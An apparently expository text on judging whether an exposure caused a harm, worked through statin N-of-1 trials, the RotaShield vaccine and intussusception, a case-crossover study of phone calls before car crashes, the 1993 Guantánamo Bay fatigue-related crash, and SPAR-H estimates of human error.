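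A grade of "probable" therefore means that a grader found the timing reasonable, thought other causes unlikely and, under WHO-UMC, saw a reasonable response when the exposure stopped. It does not measure how often the exposure causes harm, and another competent grader might well have chosen "possible". According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report, and the centre's staff assess a series of reports using Hill's viewpoints.

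## Statin muscle pain and blinded trials in single patients

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking a statin later stop, most often because of side effects such as aching muscles. Many of them have already stopped the tablets and felt better, then started again and felt worse. Restarting the drug this way is an unblinded rechallenge, like the anaesthetist's return to work, because the patients know what they are taking. They also choose when to stop and start.

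### Why stopping and restarting can mislead

*Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) lists four possible sources of pain in someone taking a statin: constant aches, aches that come and go for other reasons, the patient's expectations, and the drug. Stopping the tablets should not affect constant aches, but it can't show which of the other three is causing the pain.

Aches that come and go can mislead because people stop their tablets when they feel worst and restart when they feel well. Suppose a man's muscles ache badly in one week out of five, at random, whether or not he takes a statin. If he stops the statin in a bad week, there is an 80% chance that the next week will be better. If he then restarts, the chance of at least one bad week in the next four is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. He would therefore have relief after stopping and pain after restarting 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ 47% of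 the time, even if the statin were harmless. If a harmful statin led to this sequence every time, the likelihood ratio would still be only about 2. The relief after stopping is an example of regression to the mean, in which an extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Expectations can also cause pain. In the nocebo effect, a term that *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity* dates to 1961, people who expect a treatment to harm them develop real symptoms, even from a tablet with no drug in it. Whenever a patient restarts a statin, the expectation returns too.

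### How an N-of-1 trial works

An N-of-1 trial is a randomised trial in one person, who switches repeatedly between treatments on a schedule that he did not choose. It has five main features:

1. Repeated periods. The patient takes the statin for several periods and a placebo, an identical tablet without the drug, for several others. One period of each is not enough. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, note that people who seem to respond the first time often fail to do so the second time.
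2. Random order. If the patient took the statin all winter and the placebo all summer, the weather could explain the difference. Investigators often divide the trial into pairs of periods and randomise the order within each pair.
3. Blinding. Neither the patient nor the staff who assess him know which tablet he is taking. Without blinding, the trial measures the effect of the drug and the effect of knowing about it together.
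4. Washout. Carry-over occurs when the effect of one treatment lasts into the next period, which can make a placebo look harmful. Investigators can leave a gap between treatments for the first to wear off, or ignore the scores from the start of each period.
5. Analysis. For one person, investigators compare the average scores on the two treatments, and judge the difference against how much his scores vary between periods on the same treatment. Thirty daily scores from one month are not thirty separate tests, since a strained back could raise them all. Across people, a statistical model estimates the average effect and how much it varies. The model can also improve each person's estimate by drawing on everyone else's results, though this tends to make an unusual patient look more ordinary.

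### Twelve months of statins, placebos and empty bottles

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) is the full report of the SAMSON trial, which recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms. All had developed symptoms within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained atorvastatin, four contained placebo and four were empty. Every day they rated their symptoms on a phone app from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

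Participants could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. The analysis then replaced their later scores for that month with estimates, so that relief after stopping did not make the tablets look harmless. Forty-nine people completed the year.

| | No tablets | Placebo | Statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean symptom score | 8.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.7–11.3 | 12.1–18.7 | 13.0–19.6 |
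| Months stopped early | – | 38 of 221 (17%) | 46 of 213 (22%) |

The nocebo ratio is the share of the extra symptoms on statins that also appeared on placebo:

(placebo − none)/(statin − none) = (15.4 − 8.0)/(16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4/8.3 ≈ 0.89

Howard and colleagues give 0.90, presumably from unrounded scores. Of the 16.3 points in an average statin month, 8.0 were present without any tablets, 7.4 came from taking a tablet, and 0.9 came from the statin itself. Allowing for chance, the statin's contribution could be anywhere from about −1 to 3 points.

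The investigators had planned to calculate a ratio for each participant and average the results. This failed because some people felt much the same in statin months as in months without tablets, or even better, so the calculation divided by numbers close to zero. The average was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On the advice of an independent statistician, they instead pooled everyone's scores before calculating a ratio. Changing the main measure after seeing data is usually suspect, but here the three mean scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

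That conclusion depended on the months with empty bottles. If the trial had compared only statins and placebos, similar scores could have meant that the participants ached all the time, or that the statin's effects had carried over into the placebo months. Scores were much lower in the months without tablets, which is evidence against both explanations.

Rapid relief after stopping was not evidence that the statin had caused the symptoms either. Scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50% of occasions after a statin and 60% after a placebo.

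Symptoms varied widely among participants. One had almost none during the trial, one had intense symptoms whatever the bottle contained, and another felt worse on both kinds of tablet. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, and 18 others still gave side effects as their reason for refusing.

### A second trial and 124,000 other patients

StatinWISE, a similar trial, recruited 200 people who had stopped or were thinking of stopping statins because of muscle symptoms. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021, *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*) gave each person three two-month periods of atorvastatin and three of placebo, and used only the scores from the last week of each period to avoid carry-over. The mean symptom score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the placebo. After adjusting for differences in how many periods people completed,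 the difference was −0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14.

Only 151 people provided enough data for this comparison. Intolerable muscle symptoms led 18 people to withdraw during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period, a difference small enough to be due to chance. StatinWISE had no periods without tablets, so it can't show how much of the pain was a nocebo effect and how much would have occurred without tablets.

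Large conventional trials can detect smaller effects. Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, pooled 19 double-blind trials with 123,940 participants. Over about four years, 27.1% of those on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of those on placebo. The excess came in the first year, when the rate was 1.07 times as high on statins, or 11 extra reports per 1,000 people. By the formula (RR − 1)/RR,

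(1.07 − 1)/1.07 ≈ 0.07

so the statin caused only about 1 in 15 of the first-year reports among people taking it. For the most intensive regimens the figure was about 1 in 10.

Statins occasionally cause myopathy, a serious form of muscle damage that usually shows up in blood tests. Myopathy was 3.04 times as common on statins in the first year, so by the same formula, statins caused about two-thirds of the cases among people taking them. A doctor therefore has far more reason to blame the drug for myopathy than for ordinary aches.

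In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) used the same trials to check 66 other side effects listed in statin leaflets. Only four were clearly more common on statins: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling from retained fluid. They found no good evidence that statins caused memory loss, depression or disturbed sleep. Even trials of this size could miss a small increase in a very rare condition.

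### Whether the averages hide a few real reactions

An average near zero does not prove that a statin hurts nobody. If 1 in 15 of SAMSON's 60 participants were truly sensitive to the drug, a 20-point reaction in each of those four people would raise the overall average by only 1.3 points, well within the trial's margin of error. In StatinWISE, a two-point reaction in 1 person out of 15 would raise the average by 0.13, just inside the upper limit of 0.14. Herrett (2021), the full report on StatinWISE, accepts that a minority may have real reactions.

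Of the 113 people who received their StatinWISE results, 17 had averaged at least one point worse on the statin. This might reflect a true drug reaction, but differences of that size also arise without the drug. In the first pair of periods, a quarter of participants scored at least one point worse on the placebo than on the statin. Howard and colleagues identify one SAMSON participant who may have had a true drug reaction.

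To be confident about one person, investigators need more repetitions. Suppose each pair of periods contains one on the statin and one on the placebo, in random order. If the statin does nothing, it has a 1 in 2 chance of coming out worse in each pair. The chance that it comes out worse in every one of k pairs is

(1/2)^k

If a statin is harmless, the chance that a patient feels worse on it in all three of StatinWISE's pairs is 1/8, or 12.5%, so even that result could easily be luck. With five pairs the chance falls to 1/32, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. SAMSON's design, with four statin months and four placebo months, was somewhat better for this purpose. If every order of those months was equally likely, the four months on a harmless statin would be the worst four of the eight only 1 time in 70.

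Five pairs are a bare minimum, because a person who really reacts to the statin may not feel worse on it every time. A patient who feels worse on the statin in 90% of pairs has only a 59% chance of doing so in all five (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If investigators used eight pairs and allowed one exception, they would identify this patient 81% of the time and wrongly blame a harmless statin 3.5% of the time. Eight pairs take 16 months if each period lasts one month, and nearly three years if the periods are as long as StatinWISE's.

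Using the size of each difference, not just its direction, can shorten the trial if the reaction is large. But *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* gives three as the typical number of repetitions, which is rarely enough. *A Comparison of Four Methods for the Analysis of N-of-1 Trials* found that simulated trials of that length detected even the largest effect tested in a single patient only about a third of the time at best. With 20% carry-over, the detection rate was about a quarter.

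Testing many people also produces false positives. Suppose 5 out of 100 people who blame their statin are right, and all 100 complete eight pairs. The trials would identify about four of the five, but would also pick out about three of the other 95 by chance. All seven would need a second trial, for the same reason that researchers had to test the suspicion about Bendectin on new cases.

### Which harms suit the method

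Konigorski and colleagues recommend N-of-1 trials for chronic conditions and for treatments that act quickly, wear off quickly and do not carry over into the next treatment period. If the effect appears within days, the dates of switching between treatments can also be randomized. *Daily socket comfort in transtibial amputee with a vacuum-assisted suspension system*, the plan for a trial of artificial legs, allows 2,300 schedules within 50 days for each patient. If a patient's comfort matched the schedule perfectly, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

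The method suits statin muscle pain if the pain starts soon after the first tablet, which is why SAMSON enrolled only people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks. A reaction that took three months to develop would not show up in one-month periods. If it also took three months to fade, it could raise symptom scores during the placebo periods and hide the statin's effect.

Blinding can fail too. StatinWISE hid its tablets inside capsules, but Herrett concedes that a determined participant could have opened one and tasted it. Participants who identified the statin could then have felt worse because they expected to, and these nocebo symptoms would have been mistaken for effects of the drug. Similarly, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested.

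Like any rechallenge, an N-of-1 trial is unsuitable for irreversible or dangerous harms, and for drugs such as halothane that can change how the patient reacts to later doses. SAMSON excluded anyone who had had rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that is the most severe form of myopathy. N-of-1 trials also cannot test exposures that can't be stopped and restarted, such as vaccination.

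## Rotavirus vaccine, bowel obstruction and comparing people with themselves

In 1999, investigators wanted to find out whether RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, was causing bowel obstruction. Babies cannot alternate between a vaccine and a placebo as the statin patients did with their tablets, so the investigators compared the days just after a dose with the rest of a baby's first year.

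Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea. Each year in the 1990s, it put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed about 20, and it killed about 600,000 children worldwide. In August 1998 regulators licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine for babies to take at two, four and six months. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 babies who received a rotavirus vaccine had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

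### Fifteen reports

By 7 July 1999, the government's voluntary reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. All 15 babies recovered, but eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel and one lost part of it.

The number of reports was no higher than one would expect by coincidence. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 each year. Babies had swallowed about 1.5 million doses by June, so the number of cases expected by chance in the week after a dose was

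1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

Doctors had reported only 11 such cases among babies vaccinated by then, but the CDC later estimated that about half the cases had gone unreported.

The timing was more suspicious, because 12 of the 15 babies fell ill between three and seven days after a dose and none in the first two days. Doctors are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, but that should have produced reports from the first two days as well. If 12 cases were spread at random over days 1 to 7, the chance that none would fall in the first two days is about 1.8% ((5/7)^12 ≈ 0.018). However, the pattern was tested on the same cases that suggested it, so it needed to be confirmed in others.

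In early data from a Californian health plan, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated babies. But only one case occurred in that week, and the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing vaccination anyway. Waiting would do little harm, because in most of the country the rotavirus season was still four to six months away. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* says that by the end of the year the system had 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August.

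### What the larger studies found

Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, searched hospital records in 19 states. They compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born in the same hospitals. Among the infants with intussusception, 17.2% had received RotaShield, compared with 12.8% of the healthy infants, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 if the matching is ignored. For the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the adjusted odds ratio was 21.7, with a confidence interval from 9.6 to 48.9. The effect was large but brief, so it almost disappears when researchers ask only whether a baby has ever had the vaccine.

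The team also compared 432 infants with intussusception only with themselves at other times. Their rate of intussusception 3 to 14 days after the first dose was 29.4 times their rate at other times (confidence interval 16.1 to 53.6). The researchers estimated that a national programme would cause one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. An official advisory committee had already withdrawn its recommendation of the vaccine on 22 October 1999, and the manufacturer had taken it off the market.

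Hospital statistics seemed to show a smaller effect. Murphy's results implied that vaccinating every infant would raise the number of cases by 28%, so vaccinating about 28% of them should have raised it by about 8%. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, describe a study of ten states in which admissions rose by only 1%, or 4% after allowing for an earlier decline. One possible explanation was that the vaccine only brought forward cases that would have occurred later anyway. Vaccinated infants should then have had unusually few cases in later months, but the CDC reports that more than 21 days after vaccination they had the same risk as unvaccinated infants. Admissions are also a crude measure, because up to 40% of children with intussusception stay less than a day and are not counted.

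### A cause without a known mechanism

Peter and Myers summarise a September 2001 workshop that accepted that the vaccine caused intussusception, although how it did so "remains an enigma". Natural rotavirus infection did not seem to cause the condition, and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *intussusception and rotavirus vaccination* adds that the vaccine virus multiplies much less efficiently in the gut. The monkey strain in RotaShield may have been unusual, or the cause may have been swallowing a large dose of virus at once. In mice, a monkey strain made intussusception more common and a cow strain did not, but the researchers could not produce an obstruction.

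*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) still describes the mechanism as unknown, with candidates including swollen lymph tissue, inflammation, and changes in how the bowel moves. Two later vaccines carry a much smaller risk, which varies between countries for unknown reasons. In Mexico, the rate of intussusception was about five times as high in the week after the first dose of one of them. In Brazil, the rate after the same vaccine did not rise like this following the first dose, but it doubled after the second. MDedge's *No increased intussusception risk from rotavirus vaccine in Africa* reports no increase after either dose. Perhaps some other component cause, such as a feeding practice or another vaccine given at the same visit, differs between these places. Without knowing the mechanism, researchers cannot safely assume that a rate ratio from one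 country applies in another.

### How the self-controlled case series works

Murphy's second analysis was a self-controlled case series, a design that uses only people who had the event. Researchers choose an observation period for each person, such as the first year of life, and mark a risk window in which the exposure might cause the event. They compare the rate of events inside the window with the rate during the rest of the same people's observation periods.

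Suppose an infant's usual rate of intussusception is λ per day, and the vaccine multiplies it by ρ during a window of d days. Researchers observe the infant for b days in total. If the infant has one episode, the probability that it falls inside the window is

λρd/(λρd + λ(b − d)) = ρd/(ρd + b − d)

The infant's own rate, λ, cancels out, so it doesn't matter if some babies are ten times as prone to intussusception as others. Babies who never have it provide no information about when it happens, so the study can leave them out.

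If every infant has the same b and d, the estimate of ρ is

rate ratio = (events inside/events outside) × (b − d)/d

Take 120 infants who each had one episode during 365 days, with a 12-day window after vaccination. If the vaccine were harmless, about four episodes would fall inside the windows. Suppose there were 30 inside and 90 outside:

(30/90) × (353/12) ≈ 9.8

Allowing only for sampling error, the ratio could be between about 6.5 and 15. If episodes had been as frequent in the windows as in the rest of the infants' time, there would have been about three, so the vaccine accounts for roughly 27 of the 30.

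Comparing infants with themselves cancels out anything that stays constant during the observation period, including sex, genes and long-term poverty, even if nobody has measured it. Peter and Myers report that infants from better-off families were more likely to receive RotaShield and less likely to have intussusception anyway. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants would therefore tend to understate the harm. That may be why the self-controlled estimate was higher than the case-control one, though their confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure.

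Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker (2016), in *Self-controlled case series methods*, give an example where the design changed the conclusion. A conventional study found that patients on the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel had heart attacks at 1.30 times the rate when they also took a drug to reduce stomach acid. Patients taking both drugs also had more deaths unrelated to the heart or blood vessels, which suggested that they were simply sicker. When researchers compared different periods within the same patients, the rate ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.01).

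Comparing infants with themselves does not cancel out factors that change over time. Age is a problem for infant vaccines because intussusception is most common between about four and ten months. If the infants in the worked example were vaccinated at an age when their natural rate was half what it was during the rest of the observation period, the vaccine's true effect would be nearly 20-fold, not 9.8-fold. Researchers can allow for age and season by dividing the observation period into age bands and seasons, but an unrecorded passing infection could still distort the result.

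The records must also be equally complete inside and outside the window, and voluntary reports may not be. Murphy's team avoided this problem by looking for every case in hospital records.

### When the event changes the exposure

The method assumes that having the event does not affect whether or when the person is exposed later. Intussusception violates this assumption because doctors do not give rotavirus vaccine to a child who has had the condition.

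Suppose a vaccine is harmless and 365 infants are due to receive it at the end of day 180. One of them has intussusception on each day of the year. Doctors cancel the vaccination of the 180 infants who fall ill first, and these infants drop out of the comparison because they have no risk window. Among the other 185, 12 fall ill in the 12-day window and 173 later. The formula gives

(12/173) × (353/12) ≈ 2.0

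The harmless vaccine appears to double the risk. The formula counts the first 180 days as time in which these infants could have fallen ill, but any infant who fell ill then would not be in the group. Starting the observation period at vaccination corrects this, giving 12 cases in 12 days and 173 in 173 days, a ratio of 1. If the vaccination were due on day 60, the uncorrected ratio would be only 1.2, so this bias cannot explain RotaShield's 29.4.

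*Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* (Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington, 2026) reports the same bias in Italian data on flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome. Of 174 people who developed the syndrome in the 2010–11 season, only one received the vaccine afterwards. The standard method gave a relative incidence of 7.97 in the second week after vaccination, while a version that allows for cancelled vaccinations gave 5.82.

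A postponed vaccination is less of a problem for the comparison than a cancelled one. Petersen and colleagues had recommended that, when an event delays vaccination, the comparison should leave out the days just before the dose. Whitaker and colleagues show that this is unnecessary if the delayed dose still falls within the observation period. In their example, leaving those days out makes a harmless vaccine look slightly protective, with a ratio of 0.89.

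Events can also make exposure more likely. People take painkillers after car crashes, for example, which can hide any tendency of painkillers to cause crashes.

The event also should not end the observation period, as it does when it kills the patient, because the estimated risk could then be too high or too low. If the exposure happens only once, researchers can start the observation period at the exposure and end it on the date originally planned, even for patients who died. The method also requires that the event be rare or, if it can recur, that one episode not make another more likely. When a first stroke raises the risk of a second, researchers can study only first strokes.

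### Ten minutes before a crash

The case-crossover design starts from the event and looks back. It asks whether people were exposed more often just before the event than at some earlier time. Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, used it to study 699 drivers in Toronto who had mobile phones and had been in crashes that damaged property but injured nobody. From the drivers' phone bills, they compared the ten minutes before each crash with the same ten minutes on the previous day:

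| | Phone use the day before | No phone use the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use before the crash | 13 | 157 |
| No phone use before the crash | 24 | 505 |

The 13 drivers who used the phone both times and the 505 who used it neither time provide no information about the difference between the two days. The relative risk comes from the other 181:

157/24 ≈ 6.5

The main criticism is that many people were probably not driving at that time on the previous day. Someone at home could not have crashed, and might have had less reason to use a mobile phone there than in the car. The comparison would then make phone use look unusually common before crashes even if it was harmless.

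Redelmeier and Tibshirani had anticipated this. In a pilot survey, 35% of 100 people had not been driving during the comparison period. They calculated that this would inflate the ratio by a factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.5, so they divided by that factor to reach their main result of 4.3 (confidence interval 3.0 to 6.5). They also contacted 145 of the drivers who had used their phones in either period. Among the 72 who were confident they had driven both times, the relative risk was 7.0. If the criticism explained the association, that figure should have been close to 1. The interviews relied on people's memories of an ordinary day more than a year earlier, but the correction and the interviews have different weaknesses and both indicate a substantial risk.

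The researchers might also have mistaken some calls made after the crash for earlier ones, since 39% of drivers phoned the emergency services afterwards. When sources disagreed about when a crash happened, the researchers used the earliest time reported. The relative risk was similar whether the time of the crash was known exactly (4.0) or not (4.5).

Comparing each driver with himself removes the effects of skill, eyesight and personality, but not of his mood on the day. Redelmeier and Tibshirani concede that stress might make people both phone more and drive worse. Some of their results make stress less likely to be the full explanation. The relative risk was 4.8 for calls within five minutes of the crash but only 1.3 for calls more than 15 minutes before it, and stress would probably last longer than 15 minutes. The relative risk was also 3.0 for incoming calls alone, whose timing the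 driver does not choose, though a family crisis could prompt those calls too.

Because the design looks only at exposures before the event, it still works if the event is fatal or makes people change their habits. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that it works less well when an exposure is becoming more common. During the rollout of a new vaccine, for example, people are more likely to have had a recent dose in a later week than in an earlier one, so even a harmless vaccine would appear to be linked to illness.

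### A rate ratio and a single case

Both designs suit exposures that come and go, have brief effects, and leave a dated record. An AI system's usage logs might provide such a record. Unlike an N-of-1 trial, the designs do not require anyone to plan the exposure or repeat the harm, so investigators can use them to study crashes and blocked bowels if enough people have had them. They work poorly for constant exposures, because someone who is always exposed has no unexposed time for comparison. They also do not directly measure how common the harm is, so Murphy's team needed more than the timing of the cases to estimate the number of extra cases per 10,000 infants.

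They also do not identify which cases the exposure caused. With a relative risk of 4.3, the formula (RR − 1)/RR gives a probability of at least 77% that phone use contributed to a crash that followed it within ten minutes. That is about 130 of the 170 such crashes in the study, but the phone bills cannot show which ones. The bills do not show who was at fault either, because a driver on the phone may only have failed to avoid someone else's mistake.

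The probability that the vaccine caused a child's obstruction depends on how soon after a dose the child fell ill. Two of the 15 early reports concerned Californian babies who fell ill after their first dose, one after 3 days and the other after 59. For the first, the ratio of 29.4 implies a probability of at least 97%. For the second, there is no statistical reason to blame the vaccine, because the risk was back to normal three weeks after any dose, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. CDC researchers examined bowel tissue from some vaccinated infants but found no significant clue to how the vaccine had caused the obstruction.

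## Fatigue as the cause of the 1993 Guantánamo Bay air crash

The Toronto researchers could check each driver's phone use on a bill, but air crash investigators have no such record of how tired a pilot was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had considered this problem while studying 37 earlier accidents. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) of 3 February, a letter to the aviation regulator, explains that investigators can infer what a crew did from switches, instruments and recorders, but that an error of attention or reasoning rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage. Three months later, the Board nonetheless named fatigue as a probable cause of the 1993 crash at Guantánamo Bay.

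### Eighteen hours on duty

On 18 August 1993, an American International Airways DC-8 freighter stalled and hit the ground about a quarter of a mile short of runway 10 at the US naval base in Cuba. The three crew members survived with serious injuries.

The captain and first officer had worked through two nights, according to the accident report reprinted in Albright's *Case Study American International Airways 808* (2014). They finished their first shift in Dallas at noon on 17 August, rested during the day, and went back on duty at 11 p.m. By eight the next morning they were in Atlanta and free to go. The captain was on his way home when the company called him back to take freight from Norfolk, Virginia, to Guantánamo in place of an aircraft that had broken down. He later said he had felt tired that morning, but not too tired to fly safely.

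| | Hours awake at the crash | Hours of sleep just before that |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 23.5 | 5 |
| First officer | 19 | 6 |
| Flight engineer | 21 | 6 |

The crash came at 4.56 p.m., when most people are sleepier than they were at midday.

The crew first asked for runway 28, but then the captain suggested trying runway 10 "just for the heck of it". Cuban airspace began three-quarters of a mile west of that runway, so pilots landing on it had to make a tight turn close to the ground instead of lining up at least two miles out, as airline pilots normally do. The controller told the crew to stay inside a boundary marked by a strobe light. The light was out of order, but nobody had told the controller.

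On the cockpit recording, the first officer warned the captain that he was getting in close before starting his turn, and the captain replied that he had it. The captain then had trouble finding the runway. A NASA researcher counted seven remarks about the strobe, and partway through them one of the other two crew members doubted that they would make it. The captain kept turning. In the last seven seconds, the bank angle increased from less than 30 degrees to more than 50, and the aircraft slowed until the wing stalled. After the stall warning, the captain had about five seconds to level the wings and add power, but the flight recorder showed no sign that he did either.

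The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (18 May 1994) lists the crew's impaired judgement, decision-making and flying "due to the effects of fatigue" first among the probable causes. The other causes it lists are that the captain misjudged the conditions for landing, let the aircraft slow and stall, and did not act at once to recover. Four Board members concurred in the letter's recommendations, but they might not all have worded the causes the same way.

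### The test for fatigue

The Board later wrote down how its investigators should decide such cases. The NTSB's *Methodology for Investigating Operator Fatigue in a Transportation Accident* (2006) has two steps:

1. Was the operator susceptible to fatigue? Investigators reconstruct at least 72 hours of sleep and waking from interviews, receipts, phone records and even the setting of an alarm clock. They consider how much the operator slept, whether the sleep was broken, how long he had been awake, and any illness or drugs. They also consider the time of day, since alertness is lowest between midnight and 6 a.m. and dips again between about 3 and 5 p.m.
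2. Did he perform as a tired person would, and did that contribute to the accident? Investigators look for skipped tasks, slow responses, fixation on one thing at the expense of more important ones, and failure to adapt to new information.

If an operator was short of sleep but did not act tired, investigators may report the lack of sleep as a safety problem but may not name fatigue as a cause. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada asks much the same two questions (Fox, 2018, *Presentation to Fatigue Forum 2018*).

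NASA specialists had already divided the evidence this way for the Guantánamo inquiry. Rosekind, Gregory and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of Crew Fatigue in AIA Guantanamo Bay Aviation Accident*, found that the whole crew had lost sleep over several days, had been awake a long time, and had slept at hours when the body is inclined to be awake. As evidence of impaired performance, they cited poor decisions, fixation and slow responses on the recording. The captain also testified that he had felt "lethargic and indifferent" just before the crash, though people's accounts of their own failures are not always reliable.

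The evidence for the first step is very strong, and would have persuaded an investigator who did not know that the flight had crashed. The second step is harder, because behaviour that is consistent with fatigue may be just as consistent with something else. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the behaviour is from a tired crew than from a rested crew on the same approach, but the test doesn't require investigators to estimate it.

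The ratio may be close to 1 for the remarks about the strobe. The controller had told the crew to stay within a boundary marked by a light that wasn't working, and a rested crew would probably have kept looking for it too. The captain's response to the warnings is better evidence. He had been told that he was too close and that the landing might not work, and he could have climbed away and tried again at any point until the last few seconds. But rested pilots also continue approaches they should abandon. In the Board's study of 37 accidents, the most common tactical decision-making error was failing to break off an unstable approach.

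### What would have counted against the finding

Several discoveries could have overturned the finding that fatigue caused the crash. If hotel staff and phone records had shown that the captain slept for eight hours before the night shift and again before the last flight, the investigators could not have taken the first step of establishing that he was short of sleep. The crew's tiredness would also have been irrelevant if the recording had shown him heeding the first officer and starting to climb away just as an engine failed.

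If the captain had also ignored his crew and flown steep turns when he was rested, fatigue would not be needed to explain why he did so at Guantánamo. But according to Flight Safety Australia's *Too tired to back off* (2020), a company check pilot said he showed good judgement in handling emergencies, and his co-pilots called him conscientious. This evidence roughly compares the captain with himself, as the rotavirus researchers compared infants with themselves. It is much weaker than theirs, because it relies on colleagues' general impressions and because he had probably never flown a similar approach on the flights they were describing.

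The main alternative to fatigue as an explanation was the difficulty of landing on that runway. The Board calculated that a DC-8 could in theory make the turn without banking more than 30 degrees, but thought that the pilot of a heavy aircraft was unlikely to manage it safely while staying out of Cuban airspace. From where this captain began his final turn, the chance of completing the approach was "nil". A rested captain might well have missed the runway too. The crash became inevitable only when this captain steepened the bank and let the aircraft stall. The case for fatigue is therefore stronger for his failure to abandon the approach than for his misjudging the turn.

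Investigators could have tested this directly by putting rested and tired crews through the same approach in a simulator, with the strobe out, and counting how many in each group carried on too long.

### Putting numbers on working conditions

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations need to estimate how often operators will make mistakes, including in emergencies that have never happened. They start from a standard error rate and adjust it for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions they believe change the probability of error, such as fatigue or time pressure. The Idaho National Laboratory developed one widely used method, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published it in 2005.

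SPAR-H gives a nominal error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, such as working out what has gone wrong, and 0.001 for action, such as closing a valve. The analyst then rates eight factors. Each has a multiplier of 1 in ordinary conditions, a higher one in bad conditions, and in most cases a lower one in good conditions. For actions, some of the unfavourable ratings are:

| Factor | Example of an unfavourable rating | Multiplier |
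|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely enough | 10 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 |
| Experience and training | Low | 3 |
| Procedures | Available but poor | 5 |
| Ergonomics, including displays | Poor | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for instance by long hours | 5 |
| Work processes, including teamwork | Poor | 5 |

If only one or two factors are unfavourable, the analyst multiplies the nominal rate by the multipliers. With three or more, this can produce a probability above 1. A diagnosis with multipliers of 5, 5 and 10 would have a probability of 0.01 × 250 = 2.5, which is impossible. SPAR-H then uses a correction, where HEP is the human error probability, N the nominal rate and P the product of all the multipliers:

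HEP = N × P / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

This formula gives about 0.72 for the impossible diagnosis. It is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an error by P, as a doctor multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so the result can approach 1 but never exceed it.

Take an action with a nominal rate of 0.001 under high stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and degraded fitness (5). The product P is 20, and

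HEP = 0.001 × 20 / (0.001 × 19 + 1) ≈ 0.0196

or about 2%. If the operator were rested, the two remaining multipliers would give 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. Fatigue therefore makes the error 4.9 times as likely, and by the formula (RR − 1)/RR, the probability that it contributed to a given error is at least 80%.

The same multiplier implies a much smaller relative risk when the task is very hard. Suppose a rested crew would have carried on too long in a third of attempts at runway 10, which is odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 5 to 2, or a probability of 71%. The relative risk is then only 2.1, and the probability that fatigue contributed is at least 53%. The Board's two findings are therefore in tension, because the more trouble a rested crew would have had with the approach, the less confidently anyone can blame the crash on fatigue.

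These calculations are no more reliable than the multiplier of 5, which is based largely on expert judgement and on older methods of the same kind. Nobody has counted errors by tired and rested crews across the range of tasks to which analysts apply the multiplier.

### How the predictions fared in Norway

An international study at the Halden reactor project in Norway checked such predictions against the performance of real operators. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated emergencies in a mock control room. More than a dozen teams of analysts, two of which used SPAR-H, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task and why. The organisers withheld the crews' results until the analysts had handed in their predictions, so hindsight could not influence the predictions.

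In two scenarios, a tube broke in a steam generator and the crew had to find and isolate that generator within a time limit. One of the 14 crews took too long when the signs were clear, and seven did when a second fault masked them. In another task, the panel wrongly showed a leaking valve as closed, and all seven crews that faced it missed the time limit.

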